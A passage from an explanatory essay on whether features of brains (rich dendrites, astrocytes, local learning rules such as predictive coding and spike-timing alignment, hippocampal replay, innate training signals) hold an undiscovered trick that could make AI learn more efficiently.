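Much of the saving comes from the restricted wiring. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, a unit connected to every pixel has 784 weights, but a neuron with 16 dendrites that each see 16 pixels needs only 16 × 16 + 16 = 272. Convolutional networks already save weights by connecting each unit to a small window of the image, and they save many more by using the same weights for every window. The artificial dendrites are also ordinary units that sum their inputs and apply a nonlinear function to the result, so the whole design is an ordinary network with most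 of its connections removed. This arrangement is useful, but it isn't evidence that AI needs a new kind of unit.

Researchers at the Flatiron Institute in New York have redesigned the artificial neuron. The Simons Foundation's *Biological Brains Inspire a New Building Block for Artificial Neural Networks* describes their "rectified spectral unit", which takes in the recent history of its input and picks out the features that best predict what comes next. It learns to do this without backpropagation or labelled examples. Dmitri Chklovskii, Shanshan Qin and colleagues trained a network of these units on photographs sliding in different directions, like the view from a train. The network developed filters that compare the present with the recent past, and units that respond to movement in one direction. Both resemble parts of the fruit fly's visual system.

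This is good evidence that a simple principle can explain part of a fly's brain. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because a small test with moving images doesn't show that the units can compete on a difficult task. Chklovskii says that systems like ChatGPT cannot reason or plan, but models that help solve open mathematical problems evidently can reason. A standard unit has no memory of its own, but the network around it can supply one, as transformers do by looking back at earlier words.

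Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, made a more direct comparison. They built networks from units with fading memories and varied the number of units, the complexity of each and the number of connections. With a fixed number of parameters,

parameters = number of units × (internal parameters + connections per unit)

so richer units mean fewer of them. One task was to add two spoken digits, and the other was to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. In both, the best networks had moderately complex units, and networks with very simple units or very few units did worse. When the researchers quadrupled the budget on the Wikipedia task, the best design moved from 512 units with 15 memories each to 1,024 units with 25 each.

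So the usual simple unit may not be the best use of parameters, at least in networks of this type. But Spieler and colleagues found a similar trade-off in transformers, which divide attention among several parallel "heads". A head is much more complex than a weighted sum because it multiplies queries by keys. This lets one word change how much another counts, a little as a rule in a dendrite might change how the cell responds to a sound. Developers who choose the size and number of heads are already balancing the complexity of each head against how many there are.

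### Do astrocytes extend memory?

Cells other than neurons may also compute. Biologists long regarded astrocytes, non-neuronal cells that wrap around synapses, as support cells. Brodsky's *Why AI may need to think more like the brain’s other half* describes a theory by Leo Kozachkov of IBM and colleagues in which astrocytes help store memories.

The theory concerns associative memory, the ability to recover a whole pattern from part of it. In John Hopfield's classic 1982 model, neurons influence each other in pairs, and a network of 1,000 neurons can reliably store about 140 random patterns. Later models called dense associative memories store far more by letting larger groups of neurons interact. These models seemed biologically implausible because a synapse joins only two neurons. But a single astrocyte touches many thousands of synapses, and calcium signals inside it could let those synapses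 influence one another.

Experiments link astrocytes to memory, but the storage mechanism is still theoretical. The theory predicts that disrupting signals inside astrocytes should impair recall, and Kozachkov has invited experimenters to try to disprove it. Even if the theory is right, it may offer AI little that is new. With different settings, the same model behaves as either a dense associative memory or a transformer, so AI already has something close to a functional equivalent. The theory would mainly explain how brains could perform computations that AI systems already perform.

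### A new ability or a multiplier?

Suppose an ordinary network of k units can imitate any neuron well enough. Replacing all N neurons in a brain with such networks would produce an ordinary network of kN units that does what the brain does. The neurons' complexity would then multiply the computation required, which engineers could supply with more chips.

The multiplier depends heavily on which imitation of the neuron is used. If an imitation has 3,000 parameters, each used for one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, it needs 6 million operations a second. Imitating all 16 billion neurons of the human cortex would then take about 10¹⁷ operations a second, the top of Carlsmith's range for the brain. A hundred of the chips that trained Llama 3.1 could do that much arithmetic at full speed, although moving the parameters in and out of memory would require many more. With 3 million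 parameters per neuron, the total would be about 10²⁰ operations a second.

The argument has gaps. The imitations are imperfect, and in a brain full of feedback small errors could build up. This may not matter much, because real synapses are unreliable and brains work anyway. A more serious problem is that the imitations copy a neuron with fixed connections. Living neurons learn, and their dendrites may help control which connections change, as in a model described by SyNergy (2026), a research network in Munich. An imitation that left this out could match the neuron at first but diverge from it as the neuron learned.

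The multiplier also covers only computation, and two networks that can represent the same things may need very different numbers of examples to learn them. If dendrites make the right solutions easier to find, richer units could improve data efficiency in a way that extra chips could not.

To test this, researchers could give networks of rich and ordinary units the same computation and tuning effort, then count the examples each needs to reach a given level of skill. A constant saving of, say, 20% would be useful but minor. If the saving grew from twofold to tenfold to a hundredfold as the networks got larger, ordinary units soon could not feasibly keep up, and dendrites would be a strong candidate for the trick. Another sign would be a steep rise in the computation needed to imitate a neuron as its number of inputs grew, because k would then no longer be constant. The drop from millions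 of parameters to a few thousand suggests that imitation takes only modest computation, at least for the one type of cell that researchers have imitated with so few parameters.

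## Could the trick lie in how brains change their connections?

When someone misses a catch, only some of the connections in their brain contributed to the miss. Finding which connections should change, and in which direction, is the credit-assignment problem. AI developers solve it with backpropagation. Nobody knows how brains solve it, so they may have a better learning rule than backpropagation.

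### How backpropagation assigns credit

Yuhang Song, Rafal Bogacz and colleagues at Oxford illustrated the problem in 2024 with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. Suppose an input for the river feeds one hidden unit, which feeds two outputs, one for sound and one for smell. Every weight is 1 and the units add up their inputs, so the bear expects a value of 1 for each output. One day the bear has an injured ear and smells salmon but hears nothing, so the errors (actual minus expected) are −1 for sound and 0 for smell.

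Each weight into an output can change in proportion to that output's error. The hidden unit has no correct answer of its own, so backpropagation calculates an error for it:

δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) Σₖ wₖⱼeₖ

Here eₖ is the error of output k, wₖⱼ is the weight from hidden unit j to that output, and f′(aⱼ) is how steeply the hidden unit's output changes with its total input. The weight from input i to hidden unit j then changes by ηδⱼxᵢ, where η is again the step size. In deeper networks, the same calculation is repeated for each layer, working backward from the output.

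The bear's hidden unit gets an error of 1 × (−1) + 1 × 0 = −1. Backpropagation therefore weakens the connection from the river to the hidden unit and the connection from the hidden unit to the sound. The smell prediction also depends on the river connection, so the bear will now expect to smell less salmon, even though its smell prediction was correct.

### Why it seems unbiological

In the 1980s, Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, and others argued that brains could not work this way. The best-known difficulty, called the weight transport problem, concerns the weight wₖⱼ in the formula. A computer can read it from memory, but a synapse carries signals in only one direction, so a brain would need a second set of synapses with matching strengths to send errors back.

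Another difficulty is that backpropagation first runs the network forwards, then sends errors backwards without changing the activity of the units they reach. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) note in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* that known feedback in the brain does not work like this. In backpropagation, each weight's correction also depends on all the layers above it, whereas a synapse can respond only to the signals and chemicals that reach it.

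One objection that has turned out to matter less is that most neurons either excite or inhibit the cells they contact, while an artificial unit can do both. Etter reports that networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory units can learn just as efficiently, as long as the inhibition keeps the excitation in a standard range.

### Four alternatives

**Feedback alignment.** In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the weights on the return path with fixed random numbers, and the network still learned. For example, a chain of one input, one hidden unit and one output might have an output that is too low and a random return weight that is negative. The hidden unit receives an error of the wrong sign, so its activity falls until it is negative. The output weight changes in proportion to the error times that activity, so it then falls too. Once the activity and the output weight are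 both negative, their product is positive and the output rises. The output weight now has the same sign as the return weight.

This can take a long, indirect route or fail. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2025), in *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients*, tested it on a chain of two simulated neurons. The return weight started with the wrong sign in about half the runs, which pushed the forward weights away from their targets.

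**Predictive coding.** In this theory of the cortex, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network first adjusts its activity and only then its weights. With the correct outputs held in place, the hidden units settle at the values that minimise

E = ½ Σ (activity − prediction)²

Each weight then changes by the error at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end, both available locally. For the bear, the sound stays at 0 and the smell at 1, and the hidden unit settles at ⅔. The errors are then −⅓ for the hidden unit, −⅔ for the sound and +⅓ for the smell. The connection to the smell therefore gets stronger, which makes up for most of the weakening of the river connection. With small steps, the expected smell falls by a seventh as much as the expected sound, compared with half as much under backpropagation.

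The two methods can also agree exactly. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, 2020) showed that the errors in a predictive coding network can converge to those of backpropagation in almost any network design. This requires holding the predictions at their original values while the activity settles, as the review *Predictive Coding* (2021) explains. In the bear example, the hidden error would then be −1 again. Either way, settling uses the forward weights in reverse, so predictive coding does not solve weight transport by itself.

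**Equilibrium propagation.** Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio designed this method in 2017 for networks with two-way connections, which settle into a state of low energy as a marble settles in a bowl. The network first settles freely. A small force of strength β then nudges the output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. The weight between units i and j changes by

Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β) × (sᵢsⱼ after the nudge − sᵢsⱼ before it)

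where s is a unit's activity. With a weak enough nudge, this approximates gradient descent. Each connection needs to register only the activity at its two ends, but it has to be equally strong in both directions, and the network must keep a record of the earlier state.

Geoffrey Hinton proposed the **forward-forward algorithm**, which has no backward pass, in December 2022. Each layer learns to produce a high total of squared activity for real examples and a low total for false ones. To train it on handwritten digits, Hinton wrote a label into the corner of each image, the right one for a real example and a wrong one for a false example. To classify a new image, the network can try all ten labels and pick the one that gives the highest total. Each layer also rescales its output to a standard length so that the next layer can't simply reuse its total. Hinton found that the method was somewhat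 slower than backpropagation and didn't generalise quite as well on several small problems.

### Do they work in large networks?

In 2018, Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and target propagation, which gives each layer a target activity instead of an error. Many versions did well on handwritten digits but fell well behind backpropagation on colour photographs. None scaled to ImageNet, the collection of over a million labelled photographs behind the rise of convolutional networks.

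One remedy was to let the return weights learn. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (Akrout, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) tested two ways of doing this, and both came close to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet. One is a version of a method that John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed in 1994. It makes the same changes to the forward and return weights and lets both decay slightly at every step, so their initial differences fade.

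Predictive coding took longer to scale up. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple tasks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports results close to backpropagation's with 15 hidden layers on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier combined the two methods in a ten-layer network and trained it on full-size ImageNet (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). They nudged the output both towards and away from the right answer and compared the results, which gives a more accurate correction than nudging it in only one direction. The right label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.23% of images, compared with 12.2% after backpropagation.

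So the gap on a hard image task is now about one picture in a hundred. But Kerjan and colleagues used ordinary graphics chips and convolutional layers, which share weights in a biologically implausible way. Their network is also tiny compared with a language model. The thesis *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) treats models trained on trillions of words as a much more distant goal.

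These methods offer little to a company that already has graphics chips, because they need extra computation to reach slightly worse results. They could be more useful on other hardware. Backpropagation has to finish with one layer before it can correct the layer below, and it moves a lot of information around the chip. In an analog device that settles into a stable state by itself, the physics would perform much of the computation.

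### Two results from autumn 2026

In September 2026 researchers in Bern, Heidelberg and Okinawa published a solution to weight transport that relies on the timing of spikes. The classical rule for real synapses, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens it if the order is reversed. The window is a few tens of milliseconds. Gierlich and colleagues turned this rule around:

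change = −η exp(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first, +η exp(−Δt/τ) if it fires second

Here Δt is the time between the spikes and τ is the width of the window. Suppose neurons A and B connect to each other, and the connection from A to B is stronger. B will then tend to fire soon after A more often than the reverse. The reversed rule weakens the stronger connection and strengthens the weaker one until they match. If only the return connection follows the rule, it becomes a copy of the forward one. Random firing is essential because weak connections would otherwise hardly affect the timing of the spikes.

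Gierlich and colleagues call this spike-based alignment learning. They estimate that viewing 50,000 training images would take a visual system about 5,000 seconds, and copying the weights another 320. In their main image test, an ordinary network learned the forward weights by gradient descent. Simulated spiking neurons set the return weights only for the last three of its five layers. The test therefore addresses weight transport but not the other objections to backpropagation. Mihai Petrovici, who leads the Bern group, says in the University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) that the goal is "not to replace backpropagation on conventional computers".

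A group at MIT asked how a brain could build the circuit that assigns credit in the first place. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024), in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, which appeared in its final form in October 2026, start with one stream of neurons that carries information up and another that carries errors down. Connections within and between the streams begin at random, and all of them change by nearly the same rule:

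change = η × (signal arriving at the receiver from the other stream) × (activity of the sender) − γ × (current strength)

The upward and downward cross-connections receive the same correction, so any difference between them shrinks by a fraction γ at each step. If γ is 0.01, less than 1% of the difference remains after 500 steps. Liao and colleagues proved this, but they could not prove that the whole return path comes to match the forward one, and in some runs with four hidden layers it diverged.

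Both groups tested their rules on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The table gives the share of images classified correctly.

| How the network learned | Bern's network | MIT's network |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 83.8% | 50.4% |
| The group's new rule | 79.6% | 51.9% |
| Kolen and Pollack's method | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| Feedback alignment | 69.5% | 47.9% |

MIT's rule beat backpropagation here and on five of six other image sets. These wins are limited evidence for the rule, because the MIT network has no convolutional layers and performs badly whichever rule trains it. Its four scores are within four points of one another, so the test barely separates good rules from poor ones.

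The MIT result is more interesting as biology. Liao stresses in Michalowski (2026), *How artificial neural networks build their own learning machinery*, that the brain has no external designer and must organise itself. If a few local rules can assemble the learning circuit, the genome doesn't need to specify each connection. The circuit also worked best when the return path had five to eight times as many connections as the forward path, and return connections greatly outnumber forward ones in parts of the visual system too.

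### Learning from a single experience

Classical spike-timing rules have trouble explaining how an animal learns from one event, because they usually need many repetitions and their time window is too short for most behaviour. For example, a mouse running at 20 centimetres a second covers only 4 millimetres in 20 milliseconds.

Jeffrey Magee's laboratory found a different process in the hippocampus. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* describes how his team recorded place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular spot, in rodents running on a circular track. Sometimes a cell's dendrites stayed at a raised voltage for up to about a second, which is called a plateau potential. After a single plateau, the cell began to fire at the spot where the animal had been at the time. When the researchers triggered plateaus themselves,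 the cell began to fire there 99.5% of the time.

*Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields* (Bittner, Milstein and colleagues, 2017) found that a plateau strengthens inputs that arrived seconds before or after it, even if they had not helped the cell to fire. Quanta Magazine puts the limit at six to eight seconds, long enough for the mouse to run more than a metre. The leading explanation is that each active synapse keeps a temporary chemical tag, and the plateau strengthens every synapse that has one. If a tag decays as exp(−t/τ), 37% of it remains after two seconds when τ is two seconds, but nothing measurable remains when τ is 20 milliseconds.

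This process, behavioural timescale plasticity, solves only part of the credit-assignment problem. The tags mark which synapses were active, but something still has to trigger a plateau in the right cells at the right moment. Etter describes a circuit that might trigger it. Some inhibitory neurons normally suppress the dendrites, and other neurons that respond to rewards and attention can silence those inhibitory neurons, which allows learning. Researchers have seen the plasticity clearly only in the hippocampus, though there is some evidence for it in the cortex. Daniel Dombeck of Northwestern University finds it in some hippocampal cells but not in others.

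An AI version would need a fading record of recent activity at each connection, a signal that triggers storage, and a way to confine the change to a few units so that it doesn't overwrite everything else. In 2025 Yujie Wu and Wolfgang Maass showed in simulations that a simple form of the rule can store a pattern after one exposure and later recover it from part of the pattern. Nobody seems to have tried the rule in a large language model.

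AI already has most of these ingredients. Reinforcement-learning researchers have used fading records of this kind, called eligibility traces, since the 1980s, and a transformer can use a fact it has read once, as long as the text is still in its context window. This plasticity would add something new if it let a model store such a fact permanently without damaging the rest of its knowledge.

### A fast memory and a slow one

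Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old knowledge during new learning. In McClelland's 1995 theory of complementary learning systems, brains avoid it because the fast-learning hippocampus replays memories to the slow-learning cortex.

The two structures do different jobs, which call for different learning speeds. Suppose a child estimates how likely a dog is to be friendly, and updates the estimate after each dog:

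estimate ← estimate + η × (latest experience − estimate)

With an η of 0.01 and an estimate of 0.95, one bite lowers the estimate only to about 0.94. That change is reasonable for dogs in general but too small to make the child avoid this dog. With an η of 1, the child would remember the bite and forget every friendly dog. So the cortex learns slowly and finds what experiences have in common, while the hippocampus records the bite at once.

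The hippocampus also keeps memories separate by using few cells for each. If every memory used a random 1% of 10,000 cells, two memories would share one cell on average, compared with 2,500 if each used half the cells. The theory fits the case of Henry Molaison, who lost much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain in epilepsy surgery in 1953. He kept many older memories and could learn new movements, but he could hardly form new memories of events.

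DeepMind's Atari player used a store of old experiences in a similar way. Later methods follow the theory more closely. In 2022 Elahe Arani and colleagues combined such a store with two slowly changing averages of a network's weights, which helped keep its older knowledge stable. Etter describes networks that generate approximate internal patterns of past experiences for replay, so they don't need to store the originals. In November 2025 Google researchers extended the approach from two speeds to several in Hope, an experimental language model in which some parts update often and others rarely.

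Another approach, elastic weight consolidation, resists changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Replay can work better, as it would for the two-weight unit that forgot its first answer. Protecting the old weights would preserve that answer but interfere with learning the new one, whereas replay would lead to weights that give both.

A chatbot that saves notes already has a fast memory alongside its slowly changing weights. It lacks an efficient and reliable way to turn those notes into lasting skill, as sleep may do with people's memories. But the principle has been public since 1995. If engineers make it work at scale, they will have developed a known idea, unless success turns out to depend on an undiscovered detail of the hippocampus.

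### A worse rule than backpropagation, or a better one?

Hinton spent much of his career looking for a way the brain might do something like backpropagation, and long regarded artificial networks as poor imitations of biological ones. In the spring of 2023, as he left Google, he said he had changed his mind. GPT-4 had perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain, yet held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a much better learning algorithm than the brain's. He also cited digital copies' ability to pool what they learn, an advantage Patel later described.

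Hinton's comparison shows that backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections. Llama 3.1 was trained on about 39 tokens for each of its 405 billion weights, whereas a 20-year-old has about 160,000 connections for every second they have lived. Because brains have many connections but little experience, evolution may have favoured a learning rule that gets the most from each experience, even if it wastes connections. Such a rule could be what AI needs even if it packs less knowledge into each connection than backpropagation does.

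There is some evidence that brains approximate backpropagation. Liao and colleagues cite recent recordings in which dendrites in the cortex received separate teaching signals during learning, including signals about errors, and disrupting signals in those dendrites impaired learning. Backpropagation also provides separate signals, whereas a burst of dopamine would deliver much the same signal to every cell. The textbook *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* also says that the cortex learns from prediction errors, which its neurons register as changes in activity over time. If accounts like these are right, the brain's version of backpropagation would mostly be useful for designing efficient chips.

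The best case for a learning method better than backpropagation comes from Song and colleagues. They argue that brains let their activity settle before changing their connections, and that this protects knowledge that did not cause the error. In their simulations, networks that did this learned better than networks using backpropagation when data were scarce, when examples came one at a time and when the task kept changing. People still do better than AI in those conditions. But the simulations were small, and nobody has shown that the advantage holds in large networks.

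Most of the large tests could not have revealed such an advantage, because they compared final accuracy after many passes through a large image set. On that measure, a rule that aims to reproduce backpropagation's corrections can do little better than match it. A more useful test would train one network with the rule and another with backpropagation on the same few examples, shown one at a time, and measure whether the performance gap grows with network size.

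## Could it lie in what brains are built to want and predict?

A training signal has to define an error before a learning rule can reduce it. For most of a language model's training, the signal is simple. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0 when p is 1 and about 4.6 when p is 1%.

In an essay for Asterisk, Adam Marblestone argues that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have barely explored training signals. He suspects that evolution gave different brain areas their own training signals at different ages.

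Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016), in *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, first set out this hypothesis. It amounts to

signal for area r at age t = Σₖ aᵣₖ(t) Lₖ

Each Lₖ measures one kind of failure, such as failing to predict a sound or to notice a face. The number aᵣₖ(t) sets how much that failure counts in area r at age t. A language model learning to predict text has one L, which counts equally throughout training.

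Young geese seem to have an error signal that switches on and off. They learn to follow a suitable object they see 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually their mother, though a boot or box also works. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes suggests that a crude innate detector trains another circuit to recognize that object as "mother" during those hours, and that the error signal then stays at zero, so the bird never unlearns it. He says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether this is correct.

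Signals like this could reduce the data a learner needs by pointing it towards things it would otherwise be slow to notice. A baby needs to learn about hands, for example, but hands take up little of what it sees. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman wrote a program that began with a simple detector for objects that set other objects moving. It labelled those objects as hands and used the labels to train a second detector, which recognised hands by their appearance. The program then learned to judge the direction of a person's gaze by assuming that people tend to look towards hands.

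The second detector can become better than the motion detector that trained it. Suppose the motion detector picks out 100 patches of video, 80 showing hands and 20 showing mistakes such as a door or a cat. Because only the hands look alike, the second detector learns mainly what hands look like. It can then find a hand that is lying still, which the motion detector would miss.

The genome could also easily hold what the hypothesis requires. Patel pointed out that a reward function can be a single line of code, and the genome has room for about 19 million lines.

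### The learning and steering subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90% of the human brain. In his view, its connections start out random and it learns nearly everything from experience. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are mostly innate, and they run reflexes and send training signals to the rest of the brain. On this account, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because different steering subsystems train similar learning subsystems.

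The steering subsystem needs its own sensory processing. If the cortex learns from scratch, the genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent spiders, so it can't wire a reflex to them. It can instead wire the reflex to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that crudely detects movement, faces and threats. An innate face detector there could explain why Zador's monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw them, even if their cortex had not yet learned anything about faces.

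Many scientists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes includes most evolutionary psychologists in this group, among them Steven Pinker. Byrnes himself thinks the cortex does learn from scratch, and the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with him. If Pinker is right, the cortex starts with a good deal of built-in knowledge, and training signals account for less of what it can do.

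### How a word could trigger an innate reaction

Evolution never encountered the English word "spider", but hearing that there is one on your back can still make you flinch. Byrnes proposes a mechanism for this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*:

1. Something small and dark skitters towards you. The superior colliculus detects it, and the steering subsystem makes you flinch. This requires no learning.
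2. A group of neurons, probably in the amygdala or striatum, receives signals from the cortex and learns to predict the flinch a fraction of a second ahead. Each flinch, or its absence, corrects the prediction.
3. The cortex has separately learned that the sight of a spider, a web and the word "spider" belong together, so they all activate some of the same neurons. Because those neurons tend to be active just before a flinch, the predictor strengthens its connections from them.
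4. Someone says there is a spider on your back. The word activates the spider neurons, they activate the predictor, and the predictor sets off the reaction.

Byrnes calls these predictors Thought Assessors. He thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands, for reactions such as laughing, crying and getting goosebumps.

A two-input example shows how a predictor learns to rely on the right concept. Let x₁ be 1 when a person is thinking about a spider, and x₂ be 1 when they see an exercise bike; otherwise each is 0. Let y be 1 if the person flinches and 0 if they don't. The predictor estimates y as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero. After each event, each weight changes by half the error (y minus the prediction) times its input.

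| Event | Prediction | Flinch? | Spider weight afterwards | Bike weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spider jumps off the bike | 0 | Yes | ½ | ½ |
| The bike alone | ½ | No | ½ | ¼ |
| A spider on a wall | ½ | Yes | ¾ | ¼ |
| The bike alone | ¼ | No | ¾ | ⅛ |

The word "spider" now produces a prediction of ¾, while the bike produces only ⅛. Byrnes accepted in a reply to a reader under the same essay that a person would be slightly wary of an exercise bike after one spider jumped off it.

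Byrnes offers two reasons why talking about spiders when none is present might not teach the predictor to ignore the word. First, the predictor may learn only while the person is attending to what is in front of them, so conversations and daydreams can activate it without changing it. Second, the steering subsystem can accept a prediction and produce the reaction, which makes the prediction come true and leaves no error to learn from.

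Attention also helps the brain avoid learning false associations from coincidences. If a spider appears while you are daydreaming about Taylor Swift, you should learn to fear spiders and not Taylor Swift. Byrnes thinks the innate detector first forces your attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream before the predictor learns anything.

This arrangement should learn faster than one that relies on reward alone. As Byrnes explains in *The short-term predictor*, a bad reward indicates that a learner went wrong but not what it should have done, so the learner has to experiment. By contrast, a flinch shows exactly what the predictor's output should have been.

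The same mechanism could attach motives to ideas that didn't exist when the brain evolved. Marblestone's example is the shame of making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. Sutskever had told Patel that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes such high-level desires, and Marblestone thinks Byrnes has essentially found one. Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and the predictors but less confident about the role of attention. He also concedes that there may be no way to connect innate reactions to learned concepts, in which case his idea that the cortex learns from scratch would be wrong.

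### Evidence from mice, songbirds and flies

Marblestone says the theory is far from validated in its details, but he cites several findings in its favour. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) measured which genes were active in about 4.4 million cell nuclei and sorted the cells into 4,998 types. The midbrain had the most diverse cells, followed by the hypothalamus and then the pons and medulla, which form the brainstem together with the midbrain. Another mouse atlas from that year, *A molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, found more than 5,000 types.

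Marblestone argues that innate circuits need many cell types because their neurons must carry distinctive molecules to find the right partners without learning, whereas a general learner can repeat a few types many times. The atlas fits this argument well and suggests that evolution put a lot of genetic detail into the regions Byrnes assigns to steering, but it doesn't show what the detail is for. The brainstem also controls breathing, heartbeat and swallowing, which would need innate wiring even if the region never trained the cortex. Only 13 of the types release dopamine, the best-known teaching signal, so most of the signals in Byrnes's theory would have to use other chemicals or share a cell type.

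Songbirds provide more direct evidence. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises its own thousands of times. According to Marblestone, dopamine neurons in its brain signal whether each note came out closer to or further from the memorised song. When the bird sings to a mate, its brain suppresses these error signals. The bird's genes can't specify which song it will hear, so its brain must be working out a reward from something it has learned. This doesn't show that one of Byrnes's predictors makes the comparison, or that children learn to speak in the same way.

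Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each of which sends signals to its own part of the mushroom body, where the fly learns associations. So even a very small brain can have many specialised teaching signals. But flies aren't very intelligent, so having many of these signals isn't enough to produce high intelligence.

All of this makes it likely that brains use varied, innate training signals, but it doesn't measure how much data those signals save, which is what matters most for AI.

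### Predicting anything from anything

Marblestone also hypothesizes that each area of the cortex may learn to infer any part of its input from any other part, such as a sound from a sight or an earlier event from a later one. He calls this omnidirectional inference. Most language models, by contrast, predict only what comes next. The cortex's inputs could include signals from the body, so it might also predict a laugh or a rise in heart rate.

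For ten variables in a fixed order, next-token prediction involves ten questions, one for each variable given those before it. In omnidirectional prediction, each variable can be known, to be predicted, or ignored, which gives 3¹⁰ combinations. Excluding the 2¹⁰ combinations with nothing to predict leaves 58,025 possible questions.

A next-token model does contain the information needed to answer them all, because its predictions multiply to give the probability of any complete sequence:

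p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

One way to fill the two blanks in "the quick brown fox _ _ the lazy dog" is to score the whole sentence with every possible pair of words and choose the best. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that means scoring 2.5 billion pairs. A system that could infer the missing words directly would need far less computation. A chatbot can solve this puzzle without the search because it can read the whole sentence before writing the answer.

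Patel asked why developers couldn't get the same ability by hiding parts of the input during training and having the model fill them in. Marblestone said that might be the way, but he worried that a model trained to fill a blank in the centre wouldn't be able to fill one on the left, whereas a powerful inference system could infer whichever part was needed at the time.

Choosing the blanks at random addresses much of this worry. Google's language model BERT was trained this way in 2018, predicting a random 15% of the tokens from the tokens on either side. No network can train on every combination of blanks, but it can generalise from the ones it has seen. Developers still chose next-token prediction for most of their largest language models, partly because it lets the model learn from every token instead of 15% of them. Since they already know how to train models to predict in many directions,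 this is a weak candidate for an undiscovered trick.

The brain might still use a better method of inference, for instance by letting its activity settle into a consistent state, as predictive coding networks do. Marblestone notes that perception takes only milliseconds, which leaves little time to try many possibilities. He suspects that the brain, like an artificial network, has learned to produce many of its answers in one quick pass.

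### Does AI already use such signals?

Language models start with a simple training signal, but developers add others later. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher score r by minimising

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores for new answers that nobody has rated. This is a lot like the spider example, in which a limited number of real reactions trains a predictor that can then respond to new cases.

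Web Directions' *Don't Fight Backprop* describes an even closer equivalent from the AI company Goodfire. A small detector learns to recognise from a model's internal activity when the model is making something up, and developers use the detector's output as a reward in further training. Like one of Byrnes's predictors, the detector connects a training signal to concepts the network formed on its own.

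Marblestone's stronger complaint is about how models learn from tasks with checkable answers. As Patel described it, when a model solves a maths problem, training reinforces every token of the attempt, including any useless steps. Marblestone was amazed that this works without a value function to estimate which steps helped, since even DeepMind's Atari-playing system estimated future rewards. But AI researchers have known about value functions for decades, and OpenAI used one in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Using them more widely might help, but it wouldn't require a discovery about the brain.

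A more important difference is timing. Developers add most of these rewards after a model has read trillions of tokens, whereas the brain's signals would act from birth and influence what a child learns first. If such signals are the reason children need so little data, an AI would probably need them from the start too.

### Motivation or ability?

Innate drives may explain what people care about better than how well they think. Byrnes concludes that social instincts are probably not essential to general intelligence, because some sociopaths have very unusual ones but still understand science and carry out elaborate plans. Social instincts interest him mainly because he wants to know how a brain-like AI could come to care about people.

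Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI would need some innate drives early in its training. His main candidates are curiosity and a tendency to pay attention to people and language. Without that tendency, a curious machine might spend all its time studying the shapes of clouds. But AI researchers already give programs a form of curiosity by rewarding them for finding something new, and Byrnes says a detector for human speech is trivial to build with today's tools.

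Language models have even less need of an instinct to attend to language, because their developers train them on almost nothing else. This is a problem for Marblestone's explanation of the data gap. A baby has to pick speech out of everything it sees and hears, while a model is given text directly and still needs thousands of times more words. Better signals could still help select which text a model trains on and what it learns from that text, but to close the gap they would have to do much more than direct its attention to language.

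Byrnes thinks the missing power lies in the cortex's learning algorithm, and that the brain's other components are either irrelevant to language models or already familiar to their developers. He notes that the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of the human brain, 79% of a chimpanzee's, 45% of a crocodile's and 22% of a frog's. This pattern suggests that flexible intelligence depends on a large learning subsystem, though size alone can't show whether its algorithm is better than backpropagation. Byrnes and Marblestone largely agree about how the brain is organised, but Byrnes expects the important discovery to be in the part that Marblestone thinks AI researchers have mostly mastered.

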